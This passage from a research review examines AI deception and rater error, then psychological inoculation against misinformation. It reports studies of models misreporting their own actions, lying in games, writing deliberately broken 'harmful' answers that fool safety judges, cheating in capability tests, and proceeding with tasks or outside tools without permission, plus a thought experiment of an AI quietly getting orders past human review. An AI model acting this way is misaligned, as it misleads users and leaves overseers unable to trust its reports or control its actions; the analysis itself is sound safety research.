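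*RLHS* (2025) comes closer to that. People shopped with the help of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained on immediate feedback, rated it, and then rated it again after learning more about how their purchase had turned out. They had approved of the help at first, but their satisfaction dropped sharply once they had better evidence. However, a disappointing purchase is not the same as a false belief about a fact.

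Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in real products, but that those products learned from their users' feedback, whereas standard RLHF relies on paid raters. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated user feedback, and argue that it rewards manipulating vulnerable users. Paid raters with no stake in the answer may be harder to manipulate in this way, but no experiment has yet compared them with users on the same generator and questions.

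## Deception that the evaluator does not explain

Wen and colleagues compared generators under the same judging conditions. This shows what a generator's training adds to false acceptance, but not what the time pressure adds. To measure that, researchers would have to keep the outputs the same and change the evaluator. Together, the two comparisons test where a failure comes from. If changing only the generator or only the evaluator changes false acceptance, the one that was changed contributes to it. Often both will contribute.

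### Dividing a failure in two

Suppose researchers collect wrong answers from a model before and after training it on human approval. A careful evaluator and a hurried one judge both sets. These invented figures are the share of wrong answers each evaluator accepts.

| Generator | Careful evaluator | Hurried evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 10% | 30% |
| Approval-trained model | 20% | 65% |

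False acceptance rises by 55 points between the best case and the worst. If the evaluator changes first, while the plain model is still in use, the rate goes from 10% to 30%, so hurry accounts for 20 points and training for the remaining 35. If the model changes first, the rate goes from 10% to 20%, and hurry then adds 45 points. The evaluator's share of the rise is therefore 20 or 45 points, depending only on the order of the changes.

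The order matters because the two changes interact. Hurrying the evaluator adds 20 points on its own, and approval training adds 10. The other 25 points appear only when a hurried evaluator judges the approval-trained model, perhaps because its mistakes are the kind that a second reading would catch. We can't assign these 25 points to the evaluator or the model alone, since undoing either change removes all of them. We could split them equally, which would give the evaluator 32.5 points and the model 22.5, but that split would be a convention that no measurement could confirm.

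The effects of hurry and training are almost independent when measured as ratios. Hurry multiplies the plain model's rate by 3 and the trained model's rate by 3.25, while training multiplies the rate by 2 with a careful evaluator and by about 2.2 with a hurried one. However, percentage points are the better guide to harm, because each accepted error can mislead someone.

People choosing a remedy can use the table without dividing the failure between the evaluator and the generator. Starting from 65%, giving the evaluator more time removes 45 points, and going back to the plain model removes 35. These reductions add up to 80 points, even though only 55 can be removed, because each includes the 25 points of interaction. A large reduction from fixing the evaluator therefore doesn't prove that the generator contributed little.

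### The same outputs under different judges

Changing only the evaluator can have a large effect on the measured rate of misalignment. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow, harmful material starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. They rescored answers that models had already written, changing the AI judge and details such as whether an answer exactly on the threshold counts as misaligned. The measured rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. A difference between two studies may therefore come from their judges rather than their models, though this result doesn't show which judge was right.

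Holding the generator fixed becomes harder if it can recognise who is judging it. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* that tests must allow for AI systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically. Changing the evaluator may also change such a system's outputs. Researchers can avoid this by recording the outputs first and showing every evaluator the same recordings, but they cannot tell from those recordings what the system would have written for an evaluator it believed was careful.

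### Misreporting a move in a game

The model's contribution to deception is easiest to see when nobody is rating its output. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had eight language models play short games in which two players each choose A or B. The model chose first, then sent the other player a message in its own words before the other player chose. Nobody told the model to lie. The researchers counted a message as deceptive if it named a different move from the one the model had made or went on to make.

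In the standard game, one player can gain only if the other loses, so a false message may help the sender. Taylor and Bergen compared it with a cooperative game, in which both players do best by coordinating, and a game in which every reward was zero. In another version of the standard game, the other player had already chosen before the message arrived, so a lie could achieve nothing. In the last version, the prompt included a reminder that lying is morally wrong. The table gives the number of deceptions in 144 rounds for the five models that deceived most in the standard game, and the total for all eight models.

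| Model | Competitive game | Cooperative game | Nothing at stake | Other player has already chosen | Reminder about lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 23 | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 32 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41 | 31 | 10 | 13 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 34 | 4 | 5 | 14 |
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | 61 | 32 | 25 | 58 |
| All eight models (1,152 rounds) | 217 | 172 | 64 | 50 | 108 |

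In the standard game, 19% of messages were false, compared with only 4% when the other player had already chosen. Careless mismatches between move and message should be about as common in both versions, so most of the false messages seem to depend on whether they could influence the other player. The cooperative game fits this explanation less well, because most models, with Claude Opus the clearest exception, lied almost as often there as in the competitive game despite having little to gain.

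These results show that models can misreport their own actions when no evaluator is present to approve the report. They are only weak evidence about ordinary use, because bluffing is normal in competitive games and a model trained on text about such games may be playing the expected role. The models are also several generations old.

### Contradictions without an incentive

Unlike games, which give a model something to win, the prompts in *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* offer no reason to deceive. Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether models deceive anyway. They gave 16 models lists of invented people and the contacts between them, and asked whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. Each question has a provable answer, so no one has to judge which answers are right.

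Wu and colleagues calculated two scores, one of which, the deceptive intention score, measures whether a model leans towards one conclusion. It is the logarithm of the model's success rate on complete chains divided by its success rate on equally long chains with a gap. A model that answers correctly on 90% of complete chains and 60% of broken ones scores log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, while a model with no leaning scores zero. The researchers also asked each question in reverse, to cancel out any preference for the word "yes".

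The deceptive behaviour score is the probability that a model gets a long question wrong but a shorter, related question right in the same conversation. Wu and colleagues treat the answer to the shorter question as the model's belief and the answer to the long one as what it chooses to express. They accept that neither this score nor the intention score is enough alone, because a high intention score could come from a consistent false belief and a high behaviour score could come from guessing. They treat high values on both as strong evidence of deception. For most models, the two scores rose together as the questions became harder, and larger models did not always score lower.

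A simpler explanation fits the same pattern: the model may lose track of long chains and then assume they are complete. Such a model would do better on complete chains than on broken ones, which would raise its intention score. It would also answer the short question correctly after failing the long one, which would raise its behaviour score. Both scores would increase with difficulty even though the model was hiding nothing. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that models deceive, although it is good evidence that they systematically contradict themselves.

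Researchers at Anthropic avoid this problem by asking each question twice. They first ask it neutrally to record what the model appears to believe, then ask it again under pressure, such as a threat or a role-play. If the answers conflict, another AI model examines the case. Because the question stays the same, its difficulty cannot explain the change. But Wu and colleagues object to treating the answer to a neutral question as honest. Also, a model that changes its answer in a role-play may only be doing what the role requires.

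### Answers that only look harmful

Some newer models deceive users even when they could easily be honest. A model can refuse when a user asks for help with something dangerous, but Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models pretend to help instead. They write an answer that sounds dangerous but contains deliberate mistakes that make it harmless.

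According to an unofficial summary of the paper, the researchers told more than 80 models that they could not be honest, helpful and harmless all at once when answering a given request, and showed them examples of giving up each one. Each model reasoned in writing, chose which to give up and then answered. Many leading models gave up honesty. Even closely related models differed sharply, as Grok 3 rarely chose to lie and Grok 4 often did.

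In another experiment, the researchers instructed models to write such fakes and gave them to eight automated judges that developers use to detect harmful answers. The fakes fooled all eight, and those from more capable models fooled them more. One judge, LlamaGuard, seemed to do better than the others, but only because it has a response bias and tends to miss harmful answers of every kind.

More capable models were better at faking but not clearly more willing to do it. Across 41 models, the correlation between capability and willingness was 0.21, which could easily be due to chance. Taylor and Bergen had found that models with better reasoning tended to deceive more, but they had only seven models with comparable scores.

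Both halves of the attribution test apply here, since changing only the evaluator or only the generator makes a great difference. As the evaluator, a probe reading the internal activity of three models flagged more than 99% of their fakes, with false alarms on fewer than 5% of ordinary answers. On mathematics problems reworded to sound harmful, one model gave false answers about 52% of the time. When the researchers changed this generator by shifting its internal activity along the direction the probe had found, the rate fell to 5% or rose to 96%, depending on which way they shifted it.

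The probe's success also distinguishes this behaviour from the convincing errors that Wen and colleagues produced with RLHF, which their own probe detected no better than chance. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different probes and models.

The models mislead the user who makes the dangerous request. The judges go wrong because they read the same text and cannot check the chemistry, but this does not show that the models were trying to fool them. A developer might welcome the deception, since a would-be attacker receives a useless recipe. But it makes safety tests unreliable, because a tester who sees a model apparently comply with dangerous requests cannot tell whether the model's safeguards have failed.

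### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

Misreporting has also appeared in a model close to release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). Jain said it also continued with tasks without asking for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

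Jain said the model was worse than its predecessor in both respects, even though it could complete harder tasks without help. If OpenAI gave the two models the same tests, the evaluator stayed the same and the difference lies in the generator. We can't tell from this comparison how the difference arose. OpenAI may have rewarded the new model for reports that its evaluators could not check against a record of its actions, in which case missing evidence would be part of the cause. The dishonesty could just as well have come from training that rewarded the model for finishing long tasks.

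*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes models cheating in all of the institute's capability tests by exploiting the test or its surroundings to complete a task. A model that cheats and then submits the result as a solution gives the tester a false belief about what it can do, although breaking the rules is not the same as lying about it.

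### Intent, incentive and indifference

Researchers disagree about what these cases have in common with the robot hand, starting with intent. Wu and colleagues define deception as a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. In 2023, Ward and colleagues formalized an intention-based definition. Roughly, a system intends an effect if it would have acted differently had the effect been certain to happen anyway. Researchers can therefore look for intent by examining what a system's choices depend on, without settling whether a machine has a mind. Taylor and Bergen's reordered game is a similar check, although they chose a definition that leaves intent out. False messages became rarer when they could not mislead anyone, as we would expect if they served to mislead.

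Gupta and colleagues think that much of the evidence does not show intent, because the same output can come from an ambiguous instruction, a role-play, a habit of finishing tasks no matter what, or a real internal goal. They cite a study in which models appeared to resist being shut down. A later investigation traced much of that behaviour to unclear instructions and the incentive to complete the task. They also examined a published test of deception whose makers had claimed 97.1% agreement with human judges, and found that 18% of its scenarios lacked the facts needed to decide whether the model had deceived anyone. They argue that a claim about behaviour needs less evidence than a claim about its cause. Most of the findings above support claims about behaviour.

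The alignment researcher Nate Soares places the cause of deception partly outside the model. He argues that deceiving people would often help a system reach its goals, and that a good general problem-solver will tend to discover such useful facts. In his invented example, an AI system orders laboratory experiments, and long orders are slow because staff review them. Training has taught the system to drop any thought of evading review, so it treats the delays as an abstract scheduling problem and finds that a long order goes through on a certain weekday after a dozen small ones. None of the steps looks deceptive, and each is a useful way of thinking that developers would not want to remove.

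If Soares is right, training a model to avoid lies that evaluators recognise offers limited protection, because the model may reach the same result in a way no evaluator has seen. His argument is a thought experiment, and real systems may not reason this way. The evaluator also matters more in this argument than it first appears, because deceiving people helps a system only if they are likely to believe the deception and act on it. An evaluator who is hard to fool therefore makes deception less useful to the system, although Soares emphasises how the system thinks.

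In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) argues that a model can deceive without any strategy. He borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between a liar, who keeps track of the truth in order to hide it, and a bullshitter, who does not care what the truth is. DeVilling thinks RLHF produces bullshitters because raters prefer confident, complete answers to admissions of ignorance. In one case, a chatbot with no access to a clock told a user that it was 3:47 in the afternoon in Tokyo. When the user objected, it admitted that it could not know the time.

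DeVilling adds that a model can estimate its own reliability perfectly and still mislead. Suppose it gives 50 answers, is 70% confident in each and gets 35 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy, but if it states every answer as plain fact, the user has no warning that 15 of them are wrong.

This account puts the failure in the ratings. It goes too far in suggesting that training gives truth no weight, because Sharma and colleagues found that raters also favour truthful replies. Indifference to truth also doesn't explain well why a model would plan a false recipe. To make a dangerous answer harmless on purpose, the model must have some idea of the correct answer. Polite lying and strategic lying are probably different failures, so evidence about one is not evidence about the other.

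### Did evaluators select this behaviour earlier?

Defenders of the argument about evaluators can reply to all these cases that the generator is a product of training. If it misreports its actions today, that may be because earlier evaluators accepted such reports. In the invented table, the difference between the two rows would then come from earlier evaluators, and only the difference between the columns would come from the present ones.

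The reply is sometimes correct. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, false acceptance rose much less when models were trained on correctness instead of approval, so a flawed reward did help to make the errors convincing. As a general claim, though, the reply needs a limit on what counts as an evaluator. If everything that ever rewarded a model counts, then evaluators explain all trained behaviour, including honest behaviour, and we learn nothing about deception from the claim.

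A falsifiable version of the claim that evaluators explain deception would say that models deceive because evaluators wrongly approved earlier examples of deception. If so, deception should be rarer before training on feedback than after it, rarer in a model that learned from better-informed evaluators, and similar to something that earned approval in training.

The evidence so far gives this version little support outside the cases of convincing errors and flattery. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports no apparent cause for why some models are willing to fake harmful answers and others are not. Panfilov and colleagues considered feedback training, reasoning ability and a general tendency to lie, and none of the three explained the difference. Training could still be the cause, since developers train their models in many undisclosed ways. Taylor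 and Bergen compared only finished models, so their results cannot settle whether it is. To test the second prediction, researchers would need to train copies of a single starting model with two different sets of evaluators, then test whether the resulting models misreport their actions.

Training can also cause deception without any false acceptance. Suppose evaluators reward a model for winning games, finishing tasks and refusing to give dangerous help, and every rating is correct. The model may still learn to pursue such results in general, and then send a false message where one would help. The evaluators rewarded skill and persistence and never approved a lie, so more time or better evidence would not have changed their ratings. Changing what the model learned would have required different tasks or a direct penalty on deception.

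If evaluators passed deceptive outputs during training, the failure was at least partly in their judging. But they had no chance to reject deception that first appeared once the model was in use, as a new combination of things it had rightly learned.

### What makes a rating wrong

All these comparisons assume that someone knows which outputs deserved rejection. In the invented table, an output can count as falsely accepted only because there is an answer key separate from the evaluators' verdicts. Such a key exists for questions of fact but not for questions that raters have the authority to settle. Coyne's account also covers two cases in between. If raters extend the designers' judgement, a rating is wrong when the designers would have decided otherwise, and the designers may overrule it. If raters supply evidence about what their community believes, a rating can be a correct report of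 a mistaken belief.

The wording of a task can change a rater's role. Coyne contrasts "Which best fits company policy?" with a question about whether an output is true, given what the rater knows. A fake recipe for a weapon might fit the policy, but it should fail the question about truth. Whether a rater is wrong to approve it depends on which question the designers asked.

The raters' role also determines which of the usual checks on ratings are appropriate. Comparing ratings with the designers' answers makes sense if raters stand in for the designers. Agreement among raters is a reasonable sign of quality when the question has a factual answer, although raters who share an error will also agree. When raters represent a divided public, accurate ratings may include disagreement. Coyne recommends splitting a rating task into dimensions and choosing a role for each. Developers could then ask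 people with the relevant knowledge whether a reply is true and a representative group whether its tone is acceptable. A single overall preference combines these judgments, so an evaluator who prefers a charming but false reply may have judged its charm correctly without considering whether it was true.

Some deception meets the designers' standard. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies censored models because they are a natural source of false and misleading answers, unlike models that researchers have trained to lie for an experiment. If a developer wants its model to deny a historical event, a rater who faithfully follows the developer's judgement will approve the denial, and so will a more careful rater. The model then learns what its developer wanted, and users come away with a false belief.

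## What inoculation does for people judging news

If evaluators' mistakes cause some AI deception, one remedy is to make evaluators harder to mislead. Psychologists have tested this mostly with news and social media posts. Their best-known method is inoculation, also called prebunking, which warns people about misleading messages and shows them weakened examples in advance. Debunking corrects a false belief that someone already holds. Researchers disagree about what inoculation does for people judging news, and whether it works on AI output is a separate question.

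### From a vaccine analogy to a browser game

The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s. A vaccine contains a weakened virus that prompts the body to make antibodies, and McGuire thought that weak arguments against a person's beliefs could prepare them for stronger ones in the same way. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes two usual components, a warning that an attack is coming and a refutation given in advance. In one study of climate misinformation, researchers warned people that some political actors mislead the public, then gave them facts and counter-arguments before they saw the misinformation in full.

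This approach works only if someone knows the false claim beforehand. Researchers therefore began to teach the techniques that many misleading messages share. In the browser game Bad News, players pose as fake-news producers and try to win followers without losing credibility. They lose if their credibility falls to zero. The game takes about 15 minutes. Players choose which stories to publish and earn a badge for each of six techniques: impersonating people, using emotional language, polarising groups, spreading conspiracy theories, discrediting opponents and trolling. Go Viral!, a similar game about COVID-19, takes five minutes and teaches three techniques.

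To test the games, researchers ask people to rate the reliability of headlines or tweets on a seven-point scale before and after playing. Most studies include a control group that plays Tetris or nothing. People usually rate false items as less reliable after playing Bad News, and the researchers concluded that players had become better at spotting misinformation.

Videos can reach more people than a game. In *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested five videos, each about 90 seconds long. The videos cover emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dilemmas, scapegoating and personal attacks. Each warns viewers about a technique, explains what is wrong with it and gives a harmless example, such as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

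In six experiments, 6,464 people watched either one of these videos or a neutral one and then rated ten invented social media posts. Each post had a manipulative version and a neutral version, and each participant saw one of the two at random. The first five experiments tested one video each. The videos improved people's ability to recognise the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations, but their ability to tell trustworthy posts from untrustworthy ones by only 0.10 to 0.32.

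Roozenbeek and colleagues also ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched one. Within 24 hours, some viewers received one question, which asked them to pick from four options the technique a headline used. One such headline claimed that we must either improve education or deal with street crime. Viewers did slightly better than a matched group who had not seen the video. The effect size (h = 0.09) corresponds to a gain of at most 4.5 percentage points and fell just short of the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance to consider meaningful.

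### Catching more fakes without judging better

People who catch more false items after training may have become better at telling true from false, or they may only have become more suspicious of all items. Signal detection theory separates the first change, in discrimination, from the second, in response bias.

The theory assumes that every item gives the reader some impression of how true it seems. True items seem truer on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader sets a cut-off, called the criterion, and flags anything below it as false. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, measured in standard deviations. The position of the criterion, c, is zero when the reader leans neither way and positive when the reader is suspicious. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*, give the formulas:

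d′ = z(share of true items accepted) − z(share of false items accepted)

c = −½ × [z(share of true items accepted) + z(share of false items accepted)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes about 0.5 and 84% becomes about 1.

A reader with d′ = 1 and no bias flags 69% of false items and 31% of true ones. The table shows what happens if training makes this reader either more suspicious or more discerning.

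| Reader | d′ | c | False items flagged | True items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 0 | 69% | 31% |
| More suspicious | 1 | 0.5 | 84% | 50% |
| More discerning | 2 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

Both kinds of training raise the share of fakes caught from 69% to 84%, so a test that contains only false items cannot distinguish them. But the suspicious reader rejects half of the true items. If half the items are false, this reader's overall accuracy falls from 69% to 67%, and if only one in ten is false, it falls to 53%.

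Including true items in the test does not solve the problem if researchers only compare the size of the two changes. Suppose a reader with d′ = 2 flags 50% of false items and 2% of true ones. If the reader's criterion shifts by 0.5 towards flagging, those rates rise to 69% and 7%. The increase is 19 points for false items and only 5 for true ones, which looks like a targeted improvement, but d′ is still 2. Many studies of misinformation measure "discernment" as the difference between ratings of true and false items, which can rise when people only become more suspicious.

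### Suspicion without better discrimination

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, applied signal detection theory to data from five earlier papers on the games Go Viral! and Bad News. They measured discrimination as the chance that a reader rates a random true item above a random false one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their measure of bias runs from −1 to 1, with higher values meaning more suspicion. The table gives results from three of the papers.

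| Group | Discrimination, before → after | Bias, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News, 13,564 online players | 0.88 → 0.91 | −0.09 → 0.04 |
| Bad News, 96 people | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Control group, 102 people | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Bad News, 58 people | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| Tetris, 60 people | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.21 → −0.14 |

The players became clearly more suspicious, while their ability to tell true news from false hardly changed. The large online sample improved a little, but Modirrousta-Galian and Higham attribute this to the test items. The test had two true items that were obviously reliable and three false ones that were more ambiguous, so extra suspicion had little effect on how players judged the true items. The study also had no control group.

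Across all the experiments combined, bias rose by 0.41 standard deviations more in the trained groups than in the control groups. Discrimination rose by only 0.08 more, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The discrimination estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 0.3 in either direction, so the games could still have produced a modest improvement that the data were too noisy to reveal.

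*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern with other methods. In the study, 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong saw fact-checks, tips for spotting false news or news coverage of misinformation, then rated three true claims and two invented false ones. In the United States, a fact-check that named the politician responsible reduced belief in the false claims by 0.35 points on a four-point scale, but also increased scepticism about the true claims by 0.11. Most of the other methods also increased scepticism about the true claims in the United States and Poland, while the effects in Hong Kong were too small to distinguish from chance.

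In his newsletter *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford treats this as independent confirmation that inoculation only makes people more suspicious. But Hoes and colleagues did not test inoculation. They found that other ways of warning people about misinformation can have this problem, which makes it more plausible that inoculation has it too but does not establish that it does.

### A larger analysis with the opposite result

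Supporters of inoculation responded with a larger analysis. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants. They found that both games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from misinformation, and that neither made people more suspicious of news overall.

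*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a preprint, reached the opposite conclusion about inoculation. It is a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once, including pairs that no single experiment has compared directly. It covers seven kinds of treatment in 30 experiments with 30,530 people. Inoculation, media literacy training and an exercise in writing letters to older relatives all made people more suspicious without improving their discrimination.

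Paying people for correct answers was the only treatment that clearly improved their ability to tell true news from false. According to the preprint's supplement, payment raised d′, the measure of that ability, by 0.199 and left the criterion almost unchanged. Inoculation raised d′ by 0.002 and moved the criterion by 0.104 towards suspicion. If a reader initially flagged 69% of false items and 31% of true ones, either treatment would raise the share of false items flagged to about 73%. Payment would lower the share of true items flagged to about 27%, while inoculation would raise it to about 35%.

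Paying people does not teach them about misinformation, so the effect of payment suggests that some of their mistakes come from not trying hard enough. But trying harder helps only when people have knowledge they are not using, which is probably why payment did not help Jakesch and colleagues' participants spot AI-written profiles.

The numbers of participants make the disagreement look more evenly balanced than it is.

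| Analysis | What it pooled | People who received inoculation | Discrimination | Suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five papers on two games | About 16,700, most of them without a control group | No clear gain | Rose |
| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments on games and videos | A share of 37,025 | Improved | No increase |
| *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* | 30 experiments on seven treatments | 729 in the main analysis | No gain | Rose |

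In the preprint's main analysis, only 729 of 19,260 people had received inoculation. The full figure of 30,530 comes from an extended analysis that added measurements taken at other times. The inoculated group may be small partly because the researchers sorted ratings into "true" and "false", treated answers at the exact middle of a scale as missing, and excluded the people who gave them. Studies of Bad News use a seven-point scale, which has a midpoint. Even with so few inoculated people, the estimate is precise enough to make an increase in d′ of more than about 0.14 unlikely.

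The analysis by Simchon and colleagues has far more data on inoculation, but Stafford points out that all of it comes from one extended research group. Sander van der Linden and Stephan Lewandowsky, who co-wrote the analysis, are leading proponents of the method. Stafford praises the open data and preregistration, and the analysis made him more inclined to think that inoculation works. He worries that the experiments may share a flaw, such as false items with unrealistically obvious signs of manipulation. If so, pooling 33 of them would make the estimate more precise without removing the flaw.

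But the critics used the same group's data, so the source of the experiments cannot by itself explain the disagreement. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham covered only the games, while Simchon and colleagues also included the videos. In Roozenbeek and colleagues' video experiments, viewers had to distinguish posts that used a manipulation technique from posts written to avoid it, and the manipulative posts were not always false. Someone who has just learned to notice frightening language will do better at this task, but may be no better at judging a frightening true story or a calm false one. This could explain part of the disagreement, though nobody has tested it directly.

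Other evidence favours inoculation. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (2023) pooled 42 studies and found that inoculation lowered the credibility of misinformation by 0.36 standard deviations and raised that of real information by 0.20. A general increase in suspicion should have lowered both. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, an inoculation about accuracy helped people reject false statements that argued for delaying climate action and did not meaningfully affect their judgements of true ones. The improvement was small (0.11 standard deviations) and came from an exploratory analysis.

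Inoculation probably improves discrimination when the test items clearly display the techniques people have just learned. The evidence that it helps them tell true news from false in general is much weaker. How much suspicion it adds also seems to depend on the items. In one experiment that Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalysed, bias rose from 0.21 to 0.36 with one set of headlines but only from 0.14 to 0.17 with another, less ambiguous set.

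*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association (2025), suggests that general scepticism could be an artefact of how researchers design their tests. In the study that compared 58 players of Bad News with 60 players of Tetris, for instance, 18 of the 21 headlines were false, so anyone who noticed had good reason to become more suspicious. But the Tetris players rated the same headlines and their bias rose much less, so the mix of headlines cannot be the whole explanation.

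### From test questions to a social media feed

Outside an experiment, people have to notice manipulation unprompted, while scrolling past other things. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do, using Roozenbeek and colleagues' video about emotional language. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through a simulated feed, watched this video or a neutral one partway through, and then kept scrolling. The researchers recorded how long people looked at each post and whether they liked or shared it.

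The video had essentially no effect on how people responded to emotional posts when the feed contained real tweets. It also did not reduce sharing of emotionally manipulative posts when the feed consisted of invented posts that used all five techniques. It reduced sharing only when every post came from the set that Roozenbeek and colleagues had written to test emotional language, and the effect was small (0.16 standard deviations). It did not reduce how often people liked the manipulative posts there.

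Wang and colleagues conclude that the training does not carry over well to realistic settings. The experiments with real tweets are a slightly unfair test because they measured emotional language, not manipulation, and a person who shares an emotional but honest tweet has not necessarily failed to apply the lesson. But in the mixed feed of invented posts, the manipulation was deliberate, and the video still did not reduce sharing.

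Other researchers have had better results with real misinformation. McPhedran, Ratajczak and colleagues (2023), in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, showed real misleading posts to 2,430 people in a simulated feed. Inoculation reduced engagement with these posts more than labelling them as false did. Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022), in *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, found that Bad News also made people more resistant to false stories that had gone viral, although the participants had chosen to visit the game's website. Less engagement with misinformation is useful in itself, but it could come from better discrimination or more suspicion.

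The effect of making people more suspicious depends on what they normally read. Pfänder and Altay summarise 67 papers with 194,438 participants. In 298 of 303 comparisons, people rated true news as more accurate than false news, and in 203 they made more mistakes about true news than about false news. Most people are therefore fairly good at telling true news from false, and tend to err towards doubt. Hoes and colleagues add that the average person seldom encounters misinformation, so a small rise in general scepticism could do more harm than a larger fall in false beliefs does good.

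### How long the effect lasts

In a 2021 study by Maertens and colleagues, the effects of the game Bad News seemed to last 13 weeks when the researchers tested people immediately after playing and again after one, five and 13 weeks. In a second experiment, they waited nine weeks between the first and second tests, and by then the effect was negligible. They concluded that the repeated tests had served as boosters, reminding people of what they had learned.

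Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis found that discrimination did not improve at any point in either experiment, so the boosters had preserved suspicion. The effects in Hoes and colleagues' study faded faster. When they surveyed their American participants again after a week, both the reduction in false beliefs and the increase in scepticism had disappeared.

Easier test items can also make inoculation seem to have a lasting benefit. In one study of Go Viral!, players were better at telling true from false a week later, but so were people who had played Tetris. The follow-up used different headlines, which seem to have been easier. The network meta-analysis also reports better discrimination after three to four weeks, but its supplement shows that the control groups improved too. After four weeks, d′ had risen by 0.18 in the control groups and had not risen in the inoculated groups.

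The most encouraging evidence that inoculation lasts comes from Instagram. In *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds*, van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues (2026) showed British users aged 18 to 34 a 19-second advertisement about emotional manipulation, with an invented headline linking yoga to a "terrifying full body cancer". They later asked these users and a control group which technique another invented headline used. Of those who had seen the advertisement, 59.6% chose emotional manipulation, compared with 38.2% of the control group. Five months later, the figures were 66.4% and 44.0%, so the gap of about 21 points had not shrunk.

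van der Linden and colleagues suggest that a single technique is easier to remember than several, and that memory largely determines how long inoculation lasts. Earlier research also found that short lessons on one technique outlast broader ones. But the Instagram figures may overstate the benefit. Only about 1% of users answered the poll, the platform did not allow proper random assignment, and the trained group included only people who had watched at least half of the advertisement. More motivated users may also have been more likely to answer after five months.

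The poll also had just one question with two possible answers, and the headline was manipulative. Without a neutral headline for comparison, it is unclear whether the advertisement taught people to recognise emotional manipulation or made them more likely to see it in any headline. The YouTube test has the same weakness, because every headline in it used one of the techniques.

### Whose job is it to deal with misinformation?

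Even if inoculation worked perfectly, it could be the wrong policy. In 2022, the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein criticised their own field for concentrating on changing individuals instead of the systems they live in. They argued that remedies aimed at individuals usually have modest effects and can draw attention and support away from regulation, which suits companies that would rather not be regulated. By the same argument, inoculation leaves each reader to defend themselves against content that a platform has chosen to promote. *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* (2025) gives changes to recommendation algorithms as an example of a system-level remedy.

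Researchers who favour inoculation can reply that it does not rule out regulation, which has its own difficulties. In a review of remedies for misinformation, Roozenbeek, Culloty and Suiter mention the scale of online content and the ethical problems of interfering with legal speech. Inoculation restricts nobody's speech and can begin without a new law. It is also cheap. Van der Linden and colleagues paid $8.25 for every thousand times Instagram displayed their advertisement.

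The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the low price of showing an advertisement is weak evidence that improving someone's judgement is also cheap. The American Psychological Association also notes in its statement that people have to choose to take part, and those who most need the training may be the least likely to do so. These trials did not test whether inoculation weakens support for regulation. The dispute over response bias also affects the objection, because if training mainly makes people suspicious, part of the burden falls on honest publishers. Their readers become less willing to believe them, while the platform goes on promoting the same content.

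## Warning and training people who judge AI output

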